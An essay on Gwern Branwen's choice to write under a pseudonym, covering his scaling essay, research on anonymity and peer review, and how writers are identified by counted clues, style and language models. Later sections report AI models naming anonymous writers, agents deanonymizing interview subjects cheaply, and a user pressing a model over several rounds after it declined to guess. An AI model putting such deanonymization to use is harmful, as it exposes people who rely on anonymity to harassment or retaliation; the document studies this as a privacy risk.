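# Writing about AI under a pseudonym: Gwern on anonymity, independence and essays that last

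## Who Gwern is and what he said about pseudonymous writing

Gwern Branwen, usually called Gwern, is the pseudonym of an independent writer who publishes long essays on his website, Gwern.net, about subjects ranging from statistics, psychology and programming to anime and online drug markets. He is best known for his writing about artificial intelligence, especially his 2020 argument that AI would keep improving mainly because people would build bigger systems. In November 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with him, in which Gwern explained briefly what the pseudonym had done for him and talked at more length about how he lived and worked.

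Branwen began by writing for Wikipedia, and in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, his annotated copy of the transcript, he credits it with everything he learned about writing. He would become obsessed with a subject, read whatever he could find on it, and write an article. He is still proud of the one on Fujiwara no Teika, a medieval Japanese poet. In the early years, Wikipedia had gaps everywhere and nobody minded an obsessive filling them. Later, he says, other editors grew hostile to long, detailed contributions and deleted them, and he decided he was often wasting his effort.

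So he moved the habit to his own website. Branwen's *About This Website* dates the file repository to September 2008, when it already held some older material, and the site's first hosting to October 2010. By November 2022 the source text had passed 4.38 million words, including documents he had transcribed. About 3.8 million people visited in the first decade. His first big success was a page about Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs, and no later page has come near its traffic.

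### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) in response to GPT-3, a language model (an AI system that learns to predict text) that OpenAI had announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, which was 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. The design was already two years old, but the bigger model had an ability nobody had designed into it: it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

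Gwern argued that intelligence comes from simple learning units and learning rules at a large enough scale. In his view, once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks with more data and computing power, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it.

Gwern argued that a model trained to predict text could approach intelligence by correcting its errors. It first learns which letters are common and how to spell, then grammar and which words go together. Eventually its remaining mistakes are ones like predicting that ice cream in a freezer will "melt", which it can only eliminate by picking up something like knowledge of the world. Each correction of this sort lowers the average error by a minute amount, so getting there takes a lot of data and computing power. He admitted in the same essay that this argument had always felt to him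 like a magic trick. The measured results persuaded him, because he had expected the gains to tail off at around 100 billion parameters and at GPT-3's size they had not.

People in AI read the essay partly because so few others were making the case. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalls that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the waste of training so large a model. He told Patel that the dismissive reaction on Twitter had made him angry enough to write. In *Gwern*, the original publication of the interview, Patel describes Branwen as one of the only people outside OpenAI in 2020 with a detailed theory of how AI was progressing. Patel also says that Branwen "deeply influenced the people building AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), but he names nobody, so the claim rests on his word. Kagan-Kans (2025), in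 *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an article for *The American Scholar*, also describes a devoted following and credits Branwen with predicting the rapid growth of language models.

Gwern's record is good but not perfect. He took the idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and never claimed it as his own. He had thought for years that they were wrong, and he wrote in the essay, "I was wrong and they were right." He did not forecast which abilities would appear at what model size; he asked himself that question and answered, "I don't know." He also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race between companies, but he conceded in a 2025 note on the same page that it roughly had.

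The thesis has held up in part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still treats prediction error as a good forecast of how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from text. (Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, was lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws that Gwern relied on.) But that error does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn from rewards to solve science problems and write code. Better methods have also contributed a lot to progress, alongside size. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

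### How the interview was made

Gwern and Patel had met at a private conference and got on. In August 2024 they talked in person for several hours, then together prepared a transcript of more than 15,000 words, moving some questions, cutting padding and adding links. Patel could ask about anything. Gwern's one condition was that Patel publish only text, because Gwern wanted privacy and worried about long-term trends in computer security.

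Patel still wanted a video because, according to Gwern, almost nobody who watches the podcast will read a transcript. None of the voice actors, computer animation or synthetic voice worked out, so Patel re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, who spoke Gwern's words, and then replaced Painter on screen with an avatar. The episode came out on 13 November 2024. Quite a few viewers complained that the "AI voice" sounded robotic, and Painter responded by making a T-shirt that read "I AM NOT GWERN". In his introduction, Patel describes the voice-over as part of the original proposal, but in both accounts the audience got Gwern's words without his face or voice.

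The interview is limited evidence of what Gwern thinks, for two reasons. First, the copy on Gwern.net contains later additions in square brackets, including a comparison of old and new graphics chips that is missing from Patel's version, so Patel's is the safer guide to what Gwern said in 2024. Second, little of the interview concerns the pseudonym. Patel opens with a single question about it, Gwern answers in two short paragraphs, and they move on to the automation of companies just over a minute into an episode of more than an hour and a half. Patel also asked only about the "most underrated benefit of anonymity", so Gwern had no reason to bring up the drawbacks, and he didn't.

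### Anonymity, pseudonyms and stable pseudonyms

Patel calls Gwern both "pseudonymous" and "anonymous" in the introduction, and Gwern talked about "anonymity". Mixing the terms does no harm in conversation, but the difference is large for a writer choosing between them, because an unsigned text and a long-lived pen name offer quite different things.

Anonymity means not being identifiable as a particular person, and it comes in degrees. An article in Computing Reviews describes it in the usual way, using the "anonymity set", which is everyone who could have carried out a given action. A larger set hides a person better, though some members may be more likely suspects than others.

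In November 2011 Gwern added a form to the footer of Gwern.net that let readers send him messages without giving a name. A little over two years later he had received 116, mostly corrections, praise and questions. One unsigned message, an accusation against a seller on Silk Road, led him to investigate and write a short essay. The information was useful even though he didn't know who had sent it. But the sender could earn no credit for it, and if the same person wrote again, Gwern couldn't tell from the form.

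A pseudonym is a name other than the legal one, under which a writer publishes and can build a reputation. It can be temporary. For example, a reader could open an email account under an invented name, raise one awkward matter with Gwern, and never use the account again. Gwern could reply to that account, which the form does not allow, but any trust built up in the exchange would be lost once the reader abandoned it.

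"Gwern" is a stable pseudonym, a name that a writer keeps for years so that praise, blame and past errors attach to it. Someone who doubts his latest essay on AI can go back to the 2020 one and see what he got right and what he admitted getting wrong, without knowing his legal name. Kagan-Kans quotes him urging others to write online under "stable nyms" (short for pseudonyms). His reason is that language models learn from public text, and a consistent name lets a writer influence them.

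Everything that builds a stable pseudonym's reputation also adds to the evidence about the person using it. A few million words under one name give someone trying to identify the author far more to work with than an unsigned note does.

Long before the interview, Gwern had written about how anonymous people get identified. In a 2011 essay on the manga *Death Note*, in which a detective hunts a student who can kill people by writing their names in a notebook, he works out how much each of the killer's mistakes narrows the detective's search. After a long list of real techniques for identifying people, from their browsing history to their prose style, he reaches the gloomy conclusion that "privacy is dead". He doesn't defend writing under a pseudonym there, but he gives his reasons for wanting one in the interview. Neither source contains a test of whether a pseudonym brings a writer more readers,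 or fairer ones.

### Three choices that his example combines

The title of the episode describes an anonymous writer who predicted the course of AI on $12,000 a year. That description makes it easy to treat three of Gwern's choices as one: to hide a legal name, to have no employer, and to work on the same essays for years.

Other writers have chosen just one of anonymity, independence and essays that last. Byrne Hobart, who came up in the interview, runs his own newsletter and has no employer, but he writes under his own name and publishes almost daily. A programmer who blogs in the evenings under an invented name has a pseudonym but still earns a salary from an employer. Gwern suggested a technology job with writing on the side as one way to manage, but he didn't say which name to use. Many academics spend a decade or more on one book, but they publish under their own names and a university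 pays them throughout.

In his case, the choices do depend on one another. He told Patel that early subjects such as online drug markets and behavioural genetics "don't exactly scream 'great hire'", so his writing helped push him out of ordinary employment. In principle, a pseudonym could have hidden those pages from an employer, along with the best evidence of what he could do.

By his account, Gwern's essay on scaling came mostly from following AI for years. He read Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and didn't believe them, followed Legg's updated forecasts, and then watched data sets and models grow year after year, in what he called a "gradual trickle of drops", until GPT-3 convinced him. Having no employer presumably helped, since it left him free to read all day. The pseudonym plays no part in his account. When he named others who had been right, he picked Legg and Dario Amodei,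 now the head of Anthropic, who both worked under their own names inside AI companies. So his success is weak evidence that a pseudonym helps anyone to be right. He claimed that it helped him get a hearing and protected him from retaliation.

Gwern's position, pieced together from these sources, is that a pseudonym makes people read a writer a little before dismissing him and makes retaliation harder. Donations, savings and cheap living can fund time to read and write, at least for a while. Essays that a writer keeps adding to for years can look far cleverer than any single step in making them. He did not present this approach as advice. Speaking about money, he said, "I'm not trying to be a role model." He had been lucky with early Bitcoin and didn't mind living like a monk, and he told would-be writers plainly that they could not copy him. He wanted more people to write, not necessarily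 more Gwerns, and told Patel he would be perfectly happy if someone just wrote better Reddit comments and never earned a dollar from them.

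## Deciding whether to write under a pseudonym

Gwern gave Patel two reasons for writing under a pseudonym. The more important one is that readers who know nothing about a writer can't put him in a category and dismiss him. They "have to at least read you a little bit" first, he said. The other is that people who hate what he writes can't easily punish him for it, for example by mailing heroin to his home or by swatting him, which means making a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's door.

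Many people would have ranked safety first. Gwern's ranking gives many more writers a reason to use a pseudonym, because almost all writers want readers and few have enemies who would mail them heroin.

### Getting a hearing

Peer review offers a partial test, because a journal editor can decide whether reviewers see an author's name. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper whose two authors had very different standing. Vernon Smith had a Nobel prize in economics and about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so reviewers couldn't be reacting to a difference in affiliation. The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

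The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations did not name an author. They agreed to review the manuscript before seeing whether it named one.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

These big differences for an identical paper suggest that an unknown author does better with no name than with his own, which is roughly what Gwern would predict.

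But Gwern's claim is about whether people start reading, and the experiment's closest measure of that is how many people accepted the invitation to review the paper. Of those who replied, 28.5% agreed when the invitation named Inoua and 30.7% when it named no one, a difference that could easily be chance. Naming Smith raised the figure to 38.5%. Hiding an unknown name therefore had no detectable effect on whether people agreed to review, though showing a famous one helped.

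Reviewers who knew that Inoua had written the paper when they agreed to review it were milder than those who found out later. Once Huber and colleagues adjusted for this, the unknown author's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Blog readers are more like the milder reviewers, since they usually see whose site they are on before they start reading.

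Using a pseudonym also differs from leaving the author's name off. When Gwern started his site, few people knew the name "Gwern" and it carried no university affiliation, which probably put him closer to Inoua's position than to that of the unnamed manuscript. A pseudonym can hide specific facts that readers might hold against a writer, such as nationality, age or the lack of a degree. How much that helps depends on the facts and the readers.

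Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers are swayed by who the author is. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university, and found little bias from either. But *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences may differ in other ways, so this comparison deserves less weight than an experiment.

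Hiding a name can also affect how readers judge a writer. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* reports that when a large physics publisher encouraged authors to remove their names from submissions, the more heavily cited first authors were less likely to do it. If people with impressive names tend to use them, readers may reasonably guess that a pseudonymous writer is less accomplished.

The claim that a pseudonym gets readers to consider a writer's work seems plausible if the writer's legal name would put them off, but weak otherwise.

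### Why the benefit wears off

Gwern gave some of the best evidence against his main reason for using a pseudonym when he described how people still project onto him, rather wildly. Late in the same interview, Patel asked what role he fills in people's lives. Gwern said he would like to be a sort of mentor who encourages people to read and write more, but he feared that for quite a few readers he was "either a guru or trickster devil". Admirers take everything on the site as gospel, which he really dislikes. Detractors see him as various incompatible villains, including a neo-Nazi and a communist.

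His two answers are compatible if the benefit fades with time. Readers have almost no preconceptions about a new pseudonym. After ten years of essays, many people have an opinion of "Gwern" before they open a page, perhaps based on the one essay they read or on what somebody said about him on Twitter. Some readers decide what sort of person he is from an essay on behavioural genetics. Reputations form this way under any name, and since a stable pseudonym is meant to build a reputation, it brings the writer prejudice as well as credit.

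A pseudonym may even make the caricatures worse. People who know a writer's job, face and colleagues can judge a rumour against some ordinary facts. Gwern's readers have fewer of these facts, and he can't supply more without giving away who he is. He could start again under a new name, but then readers wouldn't know that he was right about scaling in 2020.

### Retaliation and candour

Something very like the mailed heroin happened to Brian Krebs, an American journalist who reports on computer crime under his own name. In 2013 an administrator of an online crime forum collected bitcoins to buy heroin on Silk Road and have it sent to Krebs's home, planning to tip off the police once it arrived. Krebs had been reading the forum and warned the police first. Somebody had already swatted him earlier that year.

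People who carry out attacks like these need an address, and a pseudonym makes it much harder to find, but the protection is incomplete. In the introduction to his copy of the transcript, Branwen gives "past attacks" as one of his reasons for refusing to publish audio or video. A pseudonym also doesn't stop insults online.

It is natural to infer that the pseudonym made Gwern more candid, since a writer can afford to say more if his enemies can't punish him, but he did not tell Patel this. The best example is his page on Silk Road. In 2011 the news site Gawker ran an article about buying LSD on the market, and Gwern saw that readers wanted to know how ordering worked. Other people were writing coyly online that "a friend" had tried it. He ordered a prescription stimulant (Adderall, as he remembers it) and published screenshots of the whole process. Publishing such a page under his legal name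 would have been close to confessing to a crime.

Gwern's pseudonym and his lack of an employer may both have contributed to this candour, but they protect against different things. A writer with no boss can't lose a job over what he publishes. He can still be arrested, and a pseudonym protects him only a little from that, because police with a court order can demand records from a web host or a payment company. The main danger of the Silk Road page was legal, so the pseudonym probably mattered more there. His writing on behavioural genetics is legal but puts off employers, so not needing an employer probably mattered more for that work. Temperament must also have played a part, since many people who have a pseudonym and no boss never document their drug purchases.

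#### Scott Alexander's fears and what happened

The psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under the pseudonym Scott Alexander took it down in June 2020 because The New York Times was preparing an article that would print his full name. He explained that psychiatrists try to keep their private lives hidden from patients, and that he feared for his safety. He had received death threats, and angry readers had phoned his workplace, pretending to be dissatisfied patients, to get him fired.

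Those phone calls came while he was still using the pseudonym, so some hostile readers already knew who he was. But the pseudonym limited how many did, and it kept patients who searched for their doctor's name from finding the blog. An article in a national newspaper would have ended both protections.

In January 2021 he published his name himself, in the first weeks of a new newsletter called Astral Codex Ten. The Times article appeared about three weeks later. By then he had left his job at a clinic, begun setting up his own practice and accepted an offer from Substack, the newsletter company. His fear for his job was partly borne out, though he had left on his own terms. His writing did not obviously suffer, and the newsletter has a large readership and was still going in 2026. It is difficult to judge from outside whether the threats increased or whether any patients were harder to treat.

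Losing a pseudonym could hurt other writers more than it hurt Alexander, who had seven months to prepare, a large and loyal audience, and a company willing to pay him to write. A junior doctor with 200 readers would have none of these and might lose their job.

### What a pseudonym costs

A writer who hides his legal name can't prove that he has a degree, a licence or a job. He can describe them, as Alexander did when he said he was a psychiatrist, but readers have to take his word for it, and each true detail helps anyone trying to identify him. How much this matters depends on the subject. The argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* rested on published results that any reader could look up, so Gwern's qualifications hardly mattered. Readers have to trust a writer much more when he gives advice on drug doses.

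Conflicts of interest are a harder problem, because readers can't look for what the writer leaves out. For example, Gwern volunteered that he had been lucky with early Bitcoin. Readers of his Silk Road page had some reason to want to know this, since people paid in Bitcoin there, but they would have had little chance of finding out if he hadn't told them. Similarly, when a pseudonymous blogger praises an AI company, readers have little chance of finding out whether the blogger works there or owns its shares.

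A writer who has to leave his best work off his CV may lose some job opportunities, but some employers will hire him under his pseudonym. In November 2025, for example, Gwern was a writing coach at Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers, where Adam Mastroianni interviewed him for the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*. Gwern thinks he could have become an AI researcher or a manager at one of the big AI companies, though he would have regretted not being able to write. He blames his choice of subjects and dropping out of computer science for not having had either career.

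### Whether pseudonymous writers are less accountable

The usual complaint about anonymity and pseudonyms is that people behave badly when they don't have to answer for what they write. In *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, the political theorist Alfred Moore points out that people value anonymity and condemn it for the same reason, which is that it frees them from repercussions. A teenager in a repressive religious community can then talk about his sexuality, but other people can also abuse him for it.

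A better way to think about it is to separate two things that a legal name does. It lasts, so other people remember what its owner said before. It also connects what someone writes in one place to their family, colleagues and employer. A throwaway account does neither, while a stable pseudonym lasts without connecting. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, could compare all three because the Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its rules for commenters twice:

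- Until December 2013, people could comment under any name and easily open new accounts.
- From then until June 2014, new users had to verify their accounts through Facebook but could still display an invented name.
- After that, comments appeared under people's Facebook names.

Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments and scored them by computer for "cognitive complexity", which is meant to reflect whether people give reasons and consider more than one side. Long words, causal words like "because" and tentative words like "perhaps" raise the score, while negations and expressions of certainty lower it.

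Comments scored highest under stable pseudonyms. Among the 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the score rose by 0.24, so the improvement did not come only from trolls leaving. For comparison, an earlier study of debates in the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers. The score fell when real names were introduced. Moore and colleagues suggest that people had begun writing partly for their Facebook friends, with whom they argue less than with strangers.

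The fall is the less certain result. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people through the second change, all of whom had already been using their Facebook avatar on the site. They had less anonymity to lose than most commenters, so their scores are a poor guide to what happens when someone gives up a pseudonym. The site may also have changed its moderation at the same time. And the score doesn't measure politeness or truth, since an elaborate comment can be nasty or wrong.

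Still, the study is decent evidence that a name can improve how people argue even if it isn't their legal name. This probably applies fairly strongly to Gwern, because he would lose more than a decade of work, while a commenter who loses a verified account loses little. But he is accountable only through his reputation. If he libelled someone, the victim would have to find him before they could sue, whereas the Huffington Post's commenters at least had a Facebook account behind them.

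### Janus and nostalgebraist

Other people writing about AI have built reputations under pseudonyms, and their work shows when readers can do without credentials. In *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay, Janus offered a new way to think about language models like GPT-3. Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator, which continues whatever text it gets and simulates a character if the text calls for one. People worried about AI had mostly imagined something else, either an agent with its own goals or an oracle that tries to answer questions correctly. A simulator can play a liar in one conversation and a saint in the next, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real GPT.

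Scott Alexander's essay *Janus' Simulators* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) is about this idea and retells an example from janus. A user asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. Alexander explains that the first time, the model was completing a text that contained the question, not trying to answer it, and a stupid answer is quite likely in such texts.

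Janus says the word "simulator" came from "hours of GPT gameplay" rather than a deliberate search for a term. That is an unusual basis for a theory, but it suits a pseudonymous author because anyone with access to the model could try the same things and check whether the description fit.

The work also reached people inside the AI companies. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a conversation with researchers at Anthropic, the interviewer brings up the strange exchanges that janus and others had drawn from Claude, the company's model. One researcher says the behaviour took much less steering than he had expected. By November 2025 janus was working under the pseudonym at a nonprofit research institute, according to *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026).

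People still put Janus in a category, though. A wiki profile titled *Janus* mentions the author's "self-declared quasi-fictional nature", and the interviewer in *Claude Finds God* calls Janus "a weird LLM whisperer". A hurried reader could dismiss someone based on that description as easily as on a job title.

GPT-3 greatly impressed Gwern in May 2020, but the blogger nostalgebraist published a post that month calling the paper that introduced it disappointing. A few months later, nostalgebraist described the "logit lens", a useful way to see what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculations, and other researchers took it up. Because both posts carry the same name, readers can consider the doubtful judgement of the paper along with the logit lens when they assess the blogger's work.

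### When to use one

A pseudonym makes the most sense for a writer who has something definite to lose and whose subject readers can check for themselves. Examples are a psychiatrist who wants to write about politics, an employee with unpopular views, and someone describing their own illegal drug use. The case is slightly stronger if the writer's legal name would make readers expect less. People with jobs and patients probably need a pseudonym more than Gwern does.

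A real name is better when readers have to trust claims they can't easily check, as with medical advice, reporting that relies on confidential sources, and anything where they would want to know who is paying. It is also better for someone who already has a good reputation, as Smith's reviewers showed, or who wants the writing to lead to a conventional job. An academic with a strong record and uncontroversial opinions would lose a lot by using a pseudonym and gain very little.

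Writers who are unsure have reason to start with a pseudonym, provided they could live with being identified. They can reveal their legal name later, as Alexander did, and keep most of their readers, but they can't remove a legal name from essays already published under it. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that language models can already recognise some people who have published a lot, so someone who would lose their job or be in danger if identified should think hard about whether to publish at all.

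## Keeping a pseudonym when software can recognise a writer

A pseudonymous writer needs a way to tell which slips will identify him. Gwern's essay on *Death Note* shows how to measure them.

### Counting bits

Identifying information can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of people someone could be. Picking out one person among N takes log₂(N) bits. Among 7 billion people, that is about 33 bits, because halving 7 billion 33 times leaves about one person. A clue that fits one person in eight reveals 3 bits.

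In the manga, Light Yagami, the student with the deadly notebook, starts killing criminals, and a detective who calls himself L has to find him among everyone alive. Branwen reconstructs the search roughly like this:

| What L works out | People left | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|
| The killings follow a daily rhythm that fits Japan | 128 million | 5.8 |
| The killer is probably male | 64 million | 1.0 |
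| He lives in the Kanto region | 21.5 million | 1.6 |
| He has used confidential police files | 10,000 | 11.1 |
| He was probably a target of an investigator he killed | 200 | 5.6 |

L broadcasts a taunt in only one region, and learns that Light is there when Light kills the man on screen. The 10,000 and the 200 are Gwern's guesses, so the last two losses are rough estimates. But using the police files would be the worst mistake even if 50,000 people had access to them.

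Gwern says many fans blame the broadcast instead. Measured by the number of people ruled out, the timing was the worst mistake. It eliminates nearly 6.9 billion people, more than fifty times as many as all the later clues together. But on the logarithmic scale, which compares proportions, the police files matter more than the timing, because they divide the number of suspects by 2,150 while the timing divides it by 55. Killing the investigators rules out only 9,800 people, but so few suspects were left by then that it reduces Light's anonymity about as much as the timing did.

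The timing clue is plausible. Years before he watched the series, Gwern used to guess roughly where Wikipedia editors lived from the hours when they never edited, since nearly everyone is asleep at 4 a.m.

### An invented blogger

The same arithmetic works for writers. In this made-up example, a blogger never gives her name but reveals four facts about herself over several years. She works in machine learning, as do 500,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people, which reveals 14.0 bits of information about her identity. She mentions a talk at a named conference that 10,000 of them attended, which reveals another 5.6 bits. She complains about the trams in her city, where 1 in 20 of those attendees live, which reveals 4.3 more. Finally, she writes about a hobby that 1 in 100 of the remaining people share, which reveals 6.6 bits and leaves five people.

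None of these facts would identify her on its own, and she may have forgotten the first by the time she publishes the last. If she had not named the conference, 250 people would fit these facts instead of five, assuming her city and hobby are equally common among everyone in machine learning.

Bits add up like this only if each fraction is taken among the people who remain. Suppose the hobby is bouldering, which perhaps 1 in 100 people do worldwide, but 1 in 10 of the conference-goers in her city. Mentioning it then reveals 3.3 bits, not 6.6, and leaves 50 people she could be. Someone who multiplied worldwide percentages together would think her much easier to find than she is.

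### Randomness and false details

Gwern's main advice to Light is to randomise. Light can't know which patterns a clever detective will notice, so hiding them one at a time won't work. He could instead roll dice for the hour and minute of each death, which would remove even patterns he has never thought of. He could also choose victims from newspapers that people read all over the world, and wait months before acting.

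Our blogger can borrow some of this by publishing at random hours and writing about the conference a year late, without naming it. But she can't choose her subjects at random, because people read her for what she knows about machine learning, and her style is part of why they stay. Light could also have killed so discreetly that nobody looked for a killer, but going unnoticed is useless to her. Branwen tells him, "Accomplishing things, taking credit—choose one", and a writer with a stable pseudonym wants both.

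The essay also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on lying. Suppose someone reveals 100 independent yes-or-no facts about himself, or 100 bits of information, but five of them, chosen at random, are false. A searcher has to allow for every possible set of five, and there are about 75 million, so the lies reduce the information revealed by about 26 bits. That leaves 74 bits, when 33 are enough to identify anyone. Tao adds that untangling the lies may take a lot of computing, though he expects that protection to weaken as algorithms improve.

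False details work better for someone who has revealed little. If the blogger named the wrong city, a searcher who believed her would narrow the search to the wrong few people. But one of them might then get the abuse meant for her, and readers who caught the lie would have reason to doubt everything else she wrote. She would usually do better to leave the city out.

### Recognition by style

A writer's style also leaks bits of identifying information. Stylometry, the identification of authors from measurable writing habits, is much older than AI. *Pseudpocalypse* (Dynomight, 2026) describes its most famous success, a 1964 study of twelve disputed Federalist papers, essays that argued for the US constitution. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace ignored words like "war", which depend on the subject, and counted filler words like "by" and "upon", which depend more on the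 author. They concluded that James Madison had written all twelve. Such methods need a short list of possible authors. Dynomight says a typical modern result is about 95% accuracy among 50 authors, with hundreds of samples from each.

Language models can recognise a writer without a list of candidates. People who study the models use the term "truesight" for the ability to infer who wrote a text, or facts about the writer, from the text alone. The essay *Truesight* gives a plausible explanation. An economist and a teenager continue the same sentence differently, so working out who is writing helps a model predict the next word.

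In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, 125 words from an unpublished column about a television series and asked who had written them, and it named her. She writes in The Argument that she checked whether her account had given her away. A friend got the same answer on his computer, and she got it again through the developer interface. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Opus also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay from 15 years earlier, but it needed about 500 words of her fantasy novel to identify her from that.

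The model's explanations were often nonsense. One was that effective altruists famously love a film she had reviewed. So a writer who wants to disguise her style can't rely on these explanations to learn which habits to change.

Other journalists got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle of the Washington Post, whom Claude recognised from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel and from a shorter excerpt of a eulogy for her mother. Tom Chivers repeated the test with part of his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). His result is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data. All three have published a great deal under their own names, and nobody ran the test on a random sample of writers, so the results show that a model can recognise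 a writer but not how often it would.

Later results are mixed. *Claude doesn't know who you are* is by a self-described minor internet presence whom Opus 4.7 had often named. It reports that the next model, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never guessed correctly. One commenter reported that Opus 4.8 had recognised the writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post but failed on another piece, even after four rounds of persuasion. Dynomight reports that Opus 4.8 recognised the writer of a draft from its first 1,000 words.

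The commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model not to guess or the ability had declined as a side effect of other changes. If the ability is only suppressed, it could easily reappear in another model, so Opus 4.8 offers a writer little reassurance. Gwern evidently follows the question, since his *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography he was still updating in July 2026, lists a post about the same ability in Fable, a newer Claude model.

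### Recognition by what people say

Piper's test mostly concerned style, but the facts a writer reveals by accident may be the bigger danger. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could use such facts to identify people. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had language models match each profile to an account or abstain.

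They measured recall, the share of people with a match whom the system matched correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that were right. With 1,000 candidate accounts, recall was 68% at 90% precision. At that rate, a search for 1,000 people would find about 680 of them and make about 76 wrong guesses. With 89,000 candidates, recall fell only to 55%. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1%.

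These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful writer. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and they may well leave more clues than a careful writer would, even after someone removes the obvious ones. Every profile in the test also had a match to find.

A smaller experiment used people who did expect anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues had an AI agent try to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research, and it named 11. The researchers had no list of the real names, so they checked the agent's answers by hand. Two contradicted the transcripts and nine looked right. The often-quoted figure of nine out of 125 counts everyone interviewed, but the researchers tried only those 33, who were presumably easier to identify.

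A human investigator could have found many of the same clues, but in the experiments with agents each attempt cost only $1 to $4. Most pseudonymous people have been safe because nobody would spend hours looking for them, and that protection is disappearing.

Another of the team's tests shows how small facts add up. The researchers split Reddit users' comments between different film forums and tried to match the halves using only the films people discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Our blogger gave away a city, a job, a conference and a niche hobby, and Lermen warns in a blog post with the same title as the paper that these four facts together often point to just one person.

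### Can text link all of a writer's names?

Dynomight, who also writes under a pseudonym, conjectures that if someone publishes a significant amount of text under several names, the text alone is enough to link those names. About 490 million people live in the English-speaking countries, so singling one out takes 29 bits of information. Dynomight lists dozens of traits that writing reveals, from age and modesty to the spacing of dashes, and estimates that they hold 106 bits in total. If writing reveals these traits at plausible rates, a reader has more than 29 bits after 1,071 words.

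Dynomight admits to having made up many of these numbers. The main worry, as with the bouldering, is that traits are often correlated, and someone who allows too little for this will count the same information twice. The calculation also assumes a system that makes perfect use of every clue, which nobody is known to have built.

A weaker version has some support. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used a language model to find anonymous peer reviews by the same author among tens of thousands of texts, and it succeeded far more often than chance. But when Lermen and colleagues extrapolated their LinkedIn results to 100 million candidates, they got a very rough recall figure of about 27%, which would leave most people unmatched. The conjecture seems likely to come true for people who write a lot under each name, and much less certain for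 everyone else, though staying under 1,071 words doesn't guarantee anonymity.

### Recognising Gwern and finding the person

A model that attributes an unsigned essay to Gwern has linked it only to a pseudonym. To identify the person behind the pseudonym, it needs other evidence, such as writing under a legal name or a set of facts that fits only one person. Semafor reported that Claude could not identify people who had no published writing under their real names.

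That report rests on Piper's tests with her friends, and these also turned up something more worrying. She gave Claude some messages that a friend with little public writing had posted in a private chat channel. It failed to name the friend but guessed two other people in the same channel, one of them Piper. Friends pick up one another's habits, so a wrong guess can still point to the right circle. (A commenter on The Argument suspected that Claude was simply inclined to guess Piper, who was known for playing this game.)

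When software can recognise style, a writer like Gwern mainly loses the chance to write as someone else. If he posted an unsigned comment, or started again under a new pseudonym to escape the caricatures of him, a model might well recognise him. An academic with twenty signed papers and a secret blog is in more danger, because software can match the blog to the papers. Someone who has only ever published under one pseudonym is better protected, as long as the facts in the posts don't together identify them, as our blogger's did.

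### People who already know

Gwern does not hide his identity from everyone. He met Patel in person, and in November 2025 he spent much of a month among the bloggers at Inkhaven. The *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* describes him giving a short opening speech, holding office hours roughly every other day and answering questions in front of about a dozen people. His pseudonym therefore protects him mainly from strangers, who are the people most likely to target him, for example by mailing him heroin. That protection depends partly on the discretion of people who have met him.

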